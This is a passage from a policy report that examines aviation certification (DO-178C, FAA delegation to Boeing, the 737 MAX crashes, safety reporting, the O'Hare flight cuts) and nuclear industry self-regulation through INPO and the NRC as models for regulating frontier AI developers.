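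## Aviation: industry standards accepted by the regulator and checks delegated to manufacturers

Amodei wants to model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Aviation companies help write many of the technical standards they follow, and the FAA decides whether to accept them. The agency also lets manufacturers' own employees do much of its checking. Airlines have cut flights together under its direction, an arrangement close to a pacing agreement.

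### A software standard, from committee to aircraft

RTCA, a private non-profit organisation in Washington, writes technical standards in committees of manufacturers, airlines and government officials. It first published DO-178, its standard for aircraft software, in 1981, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, took about six years to write the current version, DO-178C. EUROCAE publishes an equivalent text under another number.

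DO-178C had no legal force when RTCA issued it in December 2011. The FAA recognised it in July 2013 through an advisory circular, a document that explains how companies can satisfy a regulation. The current circular, FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes the standard as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. A manufacturer that chooses this means must follow it in all applicable respects, but it can propose another. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, also allows alternatives. Its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) requires them to provide equivalent software safety and receive the regulator's approval.

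Accepting a standard is weaker than incorporating it by reference, because ignoring an accepted standard is not in itself illegal. Acceptance also lets a company with a new method take it to the regulator if competitors dominate the standards committee. Under the FAA's approach, the maker of plastic conduit in *Allied Tube* could have taken its evidence to the regulator after losing the vote.

DO-178C requires more evidence for software whose failure could do more harm. The manufacturer assesses each aircraft system and identifies the worst effect a software error could have. That effect determines the software's level and how many objectives the developers must meet, such as showing that every part of the code serves a written requirement.

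| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What tests of the code must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: normally the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew close to losing control | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | Every statement |
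| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | No set coverage |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No set coverage |

At level A, someone other than the author must check the work for 30 of the 71 objectives. The test requirements also become much stricter. Suppose software should extend the spoilers, panels that reduce a wing's lift after landing, if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has either armed the spoilers or selected reverse thrust. Four tests can satisfy level A:

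| Test | On the ground | Spoilers armed | Reverse thrust | Spoilers should extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, so they show that being on the ground affects the result by itself. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for arming the spoilers, and tests 3 and 4 for reverse thrust. If a programmer had mistakenly required both arming and reverse thrust, test 1 would reveal the error. Level C could accept a single test in which all three conditions were true, and the faulty program would pass it. Testing every combination would take eight tests here. For a decision with ten conditions, it would take 1,024, while the level A method could need as few as 11.

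None of these tests measures how often the software will fail. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and nobody could test software long enough to confirm that rate. DO-178C therefore relies on evidence of careful development. It also takes the software's requirements and the severity of a failure from earlier work on the aircraft. If engineers specify the wrong behaviour, programmers can meet every objective in the standard and still produce dangerous software.

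AI developers could adopt the idea of levels, for instance by requiring more evidence for a model that might help someone make a pathogen than for one that could only give poor travel advice. They could not adopt most of the objectives, because they train a model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line and so cannot trace each part of the model to a requirement.

The FAA also lets manufacturers develop new software using processes they established under the previous version of the standard, from 1992, if those processes have no known deficiencies. This stability suits aircraft that stay in service for decades, but AI evaluators would need to replace their tests much sooner.

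### Rules that state the outcome

In August 2017, new FAA rules took effect for aircraft with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds or less. The old rules often prescribed a particular test or design. For example, a typical single-engine aircraft had to recover from a one-turn spin within one additional turn. Under the new rules, such an aircraft must not tend to leave controlled flight by accident. A manufacturer can now comply by preventing spins with a better wing or electronic protection, instead of showing that a pilot can recover from one.

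The methods for proving such outcomes come mainly from ASTM International, a private standards body whose small-aircraft committee includes manufacturers and regulators. The FAA reviews each method before accepting it. It accepted the first group in 2018, some only with its own changes. The committee can revise a method without waiting for a new regulation. Regulations are slow, and the FAA missed the deadline Congress had set for the 2017 rules, which was the end of 2015.

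A legislature could regulate AI in the same way. It could require that a model give no substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and let a standards body write the test. The law could then stay the same when the test was replaced. But the regulator would need enough experts of its own to reject a weak test.

### Company employees who act for the FAA

Before passengers board a new type of aircraft, the FAA must approve its design, the manufacturer's production system and each finished aircraft. Congress allows the agency to delegate parts of this work. Under its current programme for companies, a unit of the manufacturer's own employees examines their colleagues' data and decides whether the data satisfy the rules. The manufacturer pays these employees, but they represent the FAA, which supervises and audits the unit.

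Regulators delegate checks to manufacturers mainly because government has too few experts. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* gives rough figures of 400 certification engineers at the FAA and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. Engineers who designed a system also know more about it than a visiting inspector could quickly learn.

Delegation should let the FAA concentrate on new and critical features while company staff handle routine findings. But the agency relies largely on the manufacturer to learn which features are new or critical. These staff also face a conflict of interest. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, later published by a House committee, 39 percent of respondents had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

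### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The new version relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down in normal flight.

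By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The delegated work included the safety assessment for MCAS. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed did not know that MCAS could now operate at low speeds, and it agreed to Boeing's request to leave the system out of the pilots' manual.

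A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board. In both cases, false data from one sensor activated MCAS, and the pilots could not keep control.

Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react when the sensor failure that triggered MCAS also set off several other alarms. A better check of the code would not have corrected this assumption, since MCAS largely did what its designers had specified.

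Boeing also had evidence against the assumption. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result but did not tell the agency.

An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and understood the system too little to judge Boeing's safety work independently. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022.

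The official inquiries disagreed about delegation. The House committee criticised the conflicts of interest that delegation created and found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that the certification system was effective. It wanted to keep delegation but improve it. However, following those procedures does little to excuse the FAA if they allowed it to miss a system that could crash the aircraft.

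Keeping all the work inside the FAA would not necessarily have prevented the second crash either. After the first, the agency estimated that the worldwide fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if MCAS was not fixed. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The case provides the strongest evidence against letting a company both describe a danger and decide how closely to examine it. AI developers would have the same power if they chose their own tests and controlled what outside evaluators saw.

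### New limits on delegation

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its main changes to delegation were:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must approve the employees who represent it, and they can contact the agency directly.
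- Supervisors who interfere with these employees' work can face fines.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on a critical design feature.

The act also ended bonuses that rewarded FAA staff for meeting manufacturers' schedules. In February 2024 an expert panel created under the act found that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members, for example through decisions about pay.

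The best-known changes to Boeing's powers concern final airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA took over this task for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, after production defects. These certificates could not have revealed the fault in MCAS, because the fault was part of the approved design. Boeing kept other delegated powers.

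Direct inspection did not prevent the next serious failure. The FAA itself was issuing the final certificate for every new 737 MAX when, on 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The panel came off because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it.

In September 2025 the FAA began a trial in which it and Boeing issued certificates for new aircraft in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026 it announced that Boeing could issue all of them for the MAX and the 787 from 20 July. Over eight months, the FAA (2026) had found "comparable production quality" in its own weeks and Boeing's. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026), in the trade publication AVweb, describes this as a safety review of Boeing's production and quality systems. The agency will continue to inspect production and monitor the company's safety culture. It had renewed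 Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025.

The trial gave the FAA a better basis for its decision than it had in 2023, when it first tried to return the power. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the earlier plan lacked objective criteria and relied on only three inspections for the 787. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing the results, so its staff may be less careful once the comparison ends. An AI regulator that delegated tests could partly avoid this problem by repeating a random sample of them without telling the developer in advance which ones.

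### Legal protection for people who report mistakes

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system carried the warning to other airlines. On 1 December a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA and NASA responded in 1976 by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. NASA runs the system because people are more willing to admit a mistake to an agency that cannot punish them. FAA rules forbid using the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

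Pilots can also avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation that the FAA learns of from another source, if they reported it within ten days and have had no proven violation in the previous five years. This gives them a reason to report quickly, and it does not protect deliberate misconduct.

Many airlines have a separate programme in which representatives of the company, the union and the FAA review employees' reports together. Federal law limits the FAA's disclosure of these reports, but it does not fully protect airlines in private lawsuits. In 2008, a federal court ordered Comair to give such reports to the people suing it after a crash in Kentucky. An airline that encourages frank reports may therefore create evidence against itself.

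AI companies could report dangerous behaviour by their models to a similar neutral body. Removing names would protect AI companies less than it protects airlines, because only a few companies train frontier models and technical details could reveal which one was involved. The body might therefore have to delay publication or combine several incidents in one report. But it would need to warn other developers at once about a weakness that attackers could exploit.

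### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Since 2007 a programme run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has also pooled flight-recorder data and safety reports from many airlines. An airline can compare its record with the industry average without seeing any named competitor's record. The pooled data reveal shared dangers but little that would help airlines coordinate fares or routes.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team uses such information to choose safety measures. It grew out of a 1997 White House commission's goal of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80 percent in ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies belong to the team, and the FAA and industry each provide a co-chair. Analysts study accidents, identify measures that could have prevented them, and estimate each measure's cost and effect. Members adopt most of the chosen measures voluntarily,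 although the FAA has made some compulsory.

According to the FAA, the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. Fatality risk is usually the share of people on board who died in each accident, added up across accidents and divided by the number of flights. A crash that kills 5 of 100 people, for example, adds 0.05 to the total. This measure reflects a passenger's risk on a flight better than a count of deaths, which would rise if airlines used larger aircraft.

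One crash can change the result a great deal. If six crashes with no survivors in 60 million flights were followed by one such crash in the next 60 million, the risk would have fallen by 83 percent. With two crashes in the later period, it would have fallen by 67 percent. The actual period ended at a favourable time, since no passenger died in a US airliner crash in 2007 or 2008. In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

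The choice of measure also matters. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the rate of fatal accidents, without weighting for survivors, had fallen by 65 percent in ten years, a large improvement but short of the commission's goal.

The 83 percent measures the whole system's improvement. The team probably helped, but it can claim only part of the credit, since the FAA also cites new aircraft, regulations and other activities. One important measure was a device that warns pilots when they are flying towards high ground. Engineers at what is now Honeywell had developed it before the team began its work. The team promoted it, and the FAA required airlines to install it. Nobody can know how quickly airlines would have adopted it without the team, and no comparable group of US airlines stayed outside the team.

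### Flight cuts at Chicago O'Hare

Airlines' agreements on flight schedules come much closer to a pacing agreement, because they limit what competitors sell. The FAA's *Congestion and Delay Reduction at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2006) traces them to 1969, when the government limited take-offs and landings at five crowded airports. Committees of airlines, with immunity from antitrust law, divided the available times by unanimous agreement. After Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, newcomers wanted times that established airlines did not want to give up, and the committees began to deadlock. In 1985 the FAA replaced the committees with rules that let airlines buy and sell their times.

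The government also granted airlines immunity in 1984 and 1987 to discuss how to reduce delays. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *House Report 107-77* (2001) says these discussions reduced delays, with no sign of higher fares or weaker competition. The committee was arguing for a new exemption and gave no fare data. Its bill would have let airlines negotiate with each other in public with an official present, subject to government approval of the result.

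In 2003 Congress passed a law with tighter limits. U.S. Code's *Title 49* sets these conditions:

- The FAA's administrator must find a meeting necessary to reduce flights at a severely congested airport, and the transportation secretary must find that it serves an important public need.
- The administrator chairs the meeting, which is open to all scheduled airlines and covers only the chosen airport and hours.
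- The FAA tells the airlines its targets at least 48 hours in advance.
- Airlines make offers to the administrator, not to each other.
- The FAA publishes a transcript within three business days of the meeting.

The law did not exempt the airlines from antitrust law.

O'Hare soon needed such a meeting. Congress had ended the airport's flight limits in July 2002, and by November 2003 United had increased its afternoon and early evening flights by more than 41 percent compared with April 2000, and American by nearly 10.5 percent. Both used smaller aircraft, so they offered fewer seats despite flying more often. Only 57 percent of arrivals were on time.

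In early 2004 American and United agreed, in separate talks with officials, to cut their flights between 1 p.m. and 8 p.m. by 5 percent. They later agreed to cut another 2.5 percent. Other airlines added flights, which made American and United unlikely to continue their cuts. As in the game between two companies, restraint became harder to sustain when competitors could take advantage of it. The FAA called a meeting of all the airlines for August.

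The FAA first asked the Justice Department whether it would challenge the procedure. The Department answered the next day that it had no current intention to act against airlines that followed the plan, but reserved the right to challenge any illegal conduct. The FAA's *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2004) reproduces both letters.

The procedure prevented direct bargaining:

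1. The FAA gave all the airlines the total number of flights in each 15-minute period, without naming the airlines that operated them, and identified the periods that were too busy.
2. Each airline then met officials in a separate, confidential session and offered to cancel or move flights.
3. The FAA added up the offers, published a new total without airline names, and repeated the sessions if necessary.
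4. If the cuts were still too small, the FAA could give each airline a private target.
5. The administrator put the resulting limits into a binding order.

An airline could make its offer depend on the FAA achieving a specified total reduction, but not on a particular competitor's cuts. For example, United could offer to remove 20 flights if the total fell by 40, without asking American to remove the other 20. This helped to solve the problem of acting alone, because an airline did not have to give up flights unless others made enough cuts too.

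The secrecy was limited because American and United operated 86 percent of O'Hare's flights, according to PBS (2004), and either could subtract its own offer from the total to estimate the other's. An AI agency that used this procedure would have the same difficulty because there are only a few frontier developers.

Sixteen airlines took part in the 2004 talks on limiting arrivals at O'Hare. The FAA had discussed a limit of 86 arrivals an hour and settled on 88 for most of the day. American and United cut their peak arrivals by about another 5 percent. Other airlines agreed not to add arrivals, though newcomers and airlines with few flights could add a small number. Business Travel News' *Feds Airlines Reach O Hare Pact* reported criticism that the deal could still stifle competition at the airport.

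The limits took effect in November 2004. FAA's *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2005) reports that average arrival delays fell by about 22 percent over the next four months, close to the 20 percent a computer model had predicted. The model supports the claim that fewer flights caused much of the improvement, but good weather helped in November and some airlines did not use all their permitted arrivals. The FAA found no sign that flights had moved to Midway, Chicago's other airport, where scheduled weekday flights had fallen by 23 percent since August.

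The limits were supposed to last six months, but the FAA extended them three times and then replaced them with a rule that ran until 2008, when a new runway was due to open. The Justice Department opposed letting the limits expire without another plan because it expected severe delays. An association of small airlines feared that American and United would add flights to block competitors. Limiting output here may have protected some competition as well as saved passengers time.

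Since 2012, the FAA has had to impose a reduction in flights if airlines at a meeting cannot agree on one and their flights exceed safe and efficient limits. This gives airlines a reason to make realistic offers, because refusing will not preserve their schedules. AI developers have no comparable reason as long as no agency can impose a limit on them.

A dispute in 2026 showed how much the method of dividing cuts matters. Airlines had scheduled up to 3,080 flights a day at O'Hare for the summer, about 15 percent more than the previous summer's peak. Justice Department staff monitored the first meeting, in March, which ended without an agreement. After a second round, the Federal Register's *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2026) set a limit of 2,708 flights a day from 17 May to 24 October.

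The FAA divided these flights according to each airline's approved schedule from summer 2025. United objected that this ignored its later growth and its larger share of the airport's gates. In a staff memo reported by Fortune (2026), American estimated that it would lose no more than 40 daily arrivals and departures, while United might lose more than 200.

The FAA replied that if it based limits on planned flights, airlines would have a reason to announce unrealistic schedules before each meeting. An AI agency that limited training runs in proportion to developers' plans would create the same incentive. Limits based on past computing power would avoid this problem but would favour companies that were already large.

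## Nuclear power: inspection by the industry's own institute

American nuclear plants have two sets of inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, checks whether they obey the law. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the plants' operators founded and pay for, compares them with the industry's best practice. INPO relies heavily on peer review, in which staff from other companies inspect one company's operations.

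### Why one accident threatened every operator

On 28 March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania because a valve stuck and operators made mistakes. Operators at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had coped with a similar stuck valve in 1977, but the crew at Three Mile Island was never taught the lesson. Although little radiation escaped, companies that had no part in the accident lost money because the NRC stopped licensing new reactors for months and other reactors from the same manufacturer had to shut down for changes.

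A presidential commission concluded that obeying regulations was not enough and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded INPO before the end of the year. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes each operator as a hostage of the others because the worst-run plant in the country could turn the public and the government against all of them, which gave careful utilities a selfish reason to improve careless ones.

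Insurance may have been another motive. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that the utilities founded INPO because they realised they were insuring each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear liability, every operator has to contribute if an accident causes more damage than private insurance covers. But in 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, while cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. The utilities were probably more worried about losing the right to run their own reactors.

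Every US nuclear operator has belonged to INPO since it began. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), its board then consisted of 14 utility executives, advised by a council made up mostly of outsiders. Its budget was $81.6 million, or about $0.8 million for each of the country's 104 reactors, and came mainly from members' dues. Employees on loan from the industry, usually for 18 to 24 months, made up about a third of its technical staff. Utilities also lent it more than 600 people for shorter assignments in 2006.

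### How an evaluation works

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. The team has 15 to 20 members, including experienced reactor operators, specialists from other utilities, and an industry executive acting as an adviser. It studies the plant's data before arriving. On site, it examines operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training, and watches control-room crews during simulator exercises.

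The team measures the plant against objectives that INPO and the industry write together. These often require more than the law does and let each plant decide how to meet them. For example, one objective in 1985 was that managers should monitor and improve the plant's work. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the evaluators found that managers spent too little time watching and coaching their staff. They recommended that managers observe work more often and check that staff had corrected known problems. The utility must answer each finding with a plan, and the next team checks whether the plan worked.

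INPO also gives the plant an overall grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). INPO reported in 2007 that the number of plants with a 1 or 2 had stayed roughly constant while its standards rose. A plant whose performance stayed the same could therefore expect a worse grade. Raising the standards makes it harder for a common standard to become a ceiling, as the carmakers' agreement on AdBlue did, but it also means the grades cannot measure how much the industry has improved.

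The team's leaders present the findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting, give the grade in private, and add concerns that are too subjective for the written report. Rees describes a second source of pressure. At an annual meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives every utility's latest grade by name, so an executive with a poor grade had to face the people whose businesses his plant endangered.

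The grades are not public, but the utilities let an insurer they own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), read INPO's evaluations. NEIL covers damage to plants and the cost of buying replacement electricity. It checks the evaluations for anything that could affect whether it can insure a member, and reportedly charges less for plants with good grades.

INPO can suspend a member that refuses to improve, which would make insurance hard to obtain. Losing insurance would matter more than paying a higher premium, because the NRC requires plants to carry property insurance. Before a suspension, INPO's chief executive approaches the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member.

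### Peach Bottom

The case of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran Peach Bottom, tested how much INPO could do to an unwilling member. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a letter to the company's directors on 11 January 1988. Austin, the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC later that month (Austin 1988).

| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and warns the chief executive | |
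| December 1985 | Gives the plant the lowest grade, 5 | |
| June 1986 | | Criticises management and fines the company $200,000 |
| October 1986 | Raises the grade to 4 | |
| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | Gives the plant a 5 again | Its chairman rebukes the executives |
| January 1988 | Writes to the company's directors | |
| August 1988 | | Proposes a $1.25 million fine |
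| April 1989 | | Allows the plant to restart |

After the first rating of 5, INPO sent a team to check on progress, brought the next evaluation forward, and had its president, Pate, meet the company's leaders in private. He found them defensive. INPO's evaluators had noticed poor supervision and bad attitudes among the operators, but Pate mentions no sign that the evaluators knew operators were sleeping on duty.

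Six engineers from General Electric discovered that operators were sleeping on duty. Philadelphia Electric had placed the engineers on the shifts in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. They first told Philadelphia Electric's managers, who did not solve the problem, and then told the NRC. According to the NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987), the agency was told on 24 March and issued its order a week later. One reactor had to shut down within 36 hours, and the other was already off for refuelling.

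Even then, the company at first refused to show INPO the records of an internal investigation. When an INPO manager read them in December, he found about seven inches of paper and no written conclusions. Witnesses had described operators playing video games, fighting with rubber bands, and on one occasion all sleeping in the control room at once.

Pate told the directors that the crews' behaviour was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He blamed senior management, noting that operators and plant managers had lost their posts while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held responsible. He also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, to the plant's co-owners and to the NRC's leaders. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), Austin resigned on 3 February, after INPO's criticism became public. The chief executive, James Everett, also left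 that year.

INPO had correctly identified the company's management as a problem more than two years before the shutdown, but it could not make the company change. Pate reports no pressure in that time from the insurer, NEIL, although the company had told INPO in 1984 to give NEIL every evaluation. The NRC's first fine had not made the company change either. The shutdown did, because the company then needed the NRC's permission to earn anything from the plant. INPO then helped to direct attention to the executives as well as the operators. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported that the NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present and former operators.

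Pate thought that the General Electric engineers had probably made the operators behave worse, because the operators resented outsiders. He advised the company against adding many more independent monitors, fearing that its own managers would feel less responsible. But outsiders who worked beside the crews every day had noticed what visiting evaluators apparently missed. This supports Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators at AI companies, provided they can also report to someone with the power to act, since telling the company had not been enough at Peach Bottom.

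### Two inspectors and one set of secrets

GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar, more comprehensive work.

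The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at each plant. After members of Congress complained that the NRC had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire without reading certain INPO reports, the agency told these inspectors in August 1990 to read every INPO evaluation of their plant. They had to check that the utility had reported any serious safety problem to the NRC, but they could not keep the evaluation or base regulatory action on it.

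INPO's staff and experts from the utilities together assess each plant's training programmes, and the separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them. The board sits in panels of five, with at most two members from utilities, and reviews each programme every four years. It can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

Congress told the NRC in 1983 to establish training requirements, but the agency relied on a policy statement that endorsed INPO's accreditation. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (1990), a federal appeals court held that Congress had required binding rules. The NRC issued them in 1993. It still accepts accreditation as a way to comply, but training is now a legal duty that the NRC can enforce if accreditation fails.

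INPO's reports on incidents caused a longer dispute. INPO sends them to all its members so that plants can learn from each other's mistakes, and gives copies to the NRC on condition that it keeps them secret. The NRC issues its own public notices about such problems, around 90 a year at the time of GAO's review. In about 12 cases over two years, it had decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry. In February 1990, for example, it dropped a notice about wrongly adjusted relief valves, a fault that could disable a safety system. The public did not get the warning that INPO had sent to the plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had covered the same problem.

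INPO told GAO that publicity would make employees less candid and utilities more defensive. It also feared that companies would aim only to meet legal requirements, because readers could mistake a public report that a plant fell short of excellence for a report that it was dangerous. Critics thought that secrecy protected the NRC as well as the plants. The campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants and concluded that the agency had failed to address issues INPO raised in all eight areas it evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. INPO's higher standards would explain some of these differences, but they would not explain why the NRC had ignored an issue that was a serious danger.

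In 1984, Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for INPO's incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records but exempts confidential commercial information. To withhold such information under an earlier test, an agency had to show that disclosure would probably make it harder to obtain or cause the company that supplied it substantial competitive harm. The Justice Department's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) describes how the case went twice from the trial court to the appeals court without settling whether the reports met that test.

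In August 1992, the full appeals court ruled by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* that information a company gives the government voluntarily is exempt from disclosure if the company would not normally make it public. INPO's reports met this test, so they stayed secret. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, was among the dissenters. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993. In 2019, it gave companies broad protection from disclosure in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, without requiring them to prove substantial competitive harm.

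AI developers could therefore share incident reports with a US agency without automatically giving them to journalists and competitors. INPO's argument about candour is plausible, especially for reports that depend on employees admitting mistakes. But Peach Bottom is a reason not to keep everything confidential. The plant's grades of 5 and 4 stayed confidential while it kept running, and the company's president resigned only after INPO's criticism became public. A system could keep interviews and technical details confidential but disclose when a company has repeatedly failed to correct a serious problem.

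### How an engineering code becomes law

INPO's objectives are not law, but the NRC makes some private standards binding. The most important come from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), the body held liable in *Hydrolevel*. Its code covers, for example, how to build a reactor's pressure vessel and how often to inspect the welds. Committees that include utilities, manufacturers and NRC staff revise it regularly.

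A new edition of the ASME code binds nuclear operators only after the NRC incorporates it by reference into its regulations. The NRC reviews the text, proposes a rule citing that edition, takes public comment and then issues a final rule. It can add conditions or leave out parts it considers too weak. If ASME later weakened the code, the legal requirement would stay the same until the NRC changed its rule.

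With the NRC's prior approval, operators can use another method if it provides an acceptable level of safety, or if following the code would cause unusual difficulty without a compensating gain in safety. The FAA is less strict about DO-178C, the aircraft software standard.

A near-accident at Davis-Besse led to a new requirement of this kind. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC ordered operators to inspect their lids without waiting for ASME to develop a detailed method. ASME's committees then wrote one, and in 2008 the NRC made it compulsory with conditions of its own. An AI regulator could likewise order an immediate check for a newly discovered danger and later replace it with a better test from a standards body.

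### Did INPO make plants safer?

Plants have improved. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic scrams (rapid emergency shutdowns) a year. By 2007 most had none, according to INPO. Workers' total radiation exposure and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. Scrams are a useful indicator because they put extreme stress on equipment, which raises the risk of a serious accident (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996, *Learning by Accident?*).

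Plants' capacity factor, which is their output as a share of what they could produce at full power all year, also rose from 63 percent to more than 91 percent. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that means about 8.0 million megawatt-hours a year instead of 5.5 million.

It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no plants outside INPO to compare with. Over the same years the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and plants replaced faulty equipment. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, lists INPO as one of several causes, alongside the utilities' own safety culture, a strong regulator and rules focused on the largest risks. Even INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities' teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff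 Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

Rees makes the best-known case for INPO's influence. He argues that INPO created a shared sense of responsibility among companies that had previously kept to themselves, and that executives changed their behaviour because they cared about their peers' opinion. He also found that INPO's power depended heavily on the NRC, which could punish companies that ignored INPO. His detailed account makes it plausible that INPO mattered, but does not establish how many emergency shutdowns or accidents it prevented.

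Changes in ownership are another possible explanation for the later improvement. From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes at the rest. For example, if scrams fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the reactors that were sold and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others, this method would attribute a reduction of 0.2 a year to the sales. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and the reactors generated more electricity.

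Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this line of research. They found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. The sales therefore probably did not make plants less safe, but the evidence that they improved safety is weak. Most of the earlier fall in emergency shutdowns took place before the first sales, so the sales cannot explain it.

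Government scrutiny may have had lasting effects too. According to *Uranium Triangle (2022)*, reactors that spent 10 percent longer under review for an operating licence later had about 4 percent fewer reportable safety events. The result holds after controlling for many other differences between plants, although unmeasured differences could still explain it.

The corrosion at Davis-Besse developed over several years without either INPO or the NRC recognising the danger. INPO called the case a defining moment and had every plant study it, which may have prevented a repetition. It is reasonable to credit INPO with spreading lessons quickly and putting pressure on weak managers, but the evidence does not show how much of the improvement was due to INPO, or that it would have worked without the NRC.

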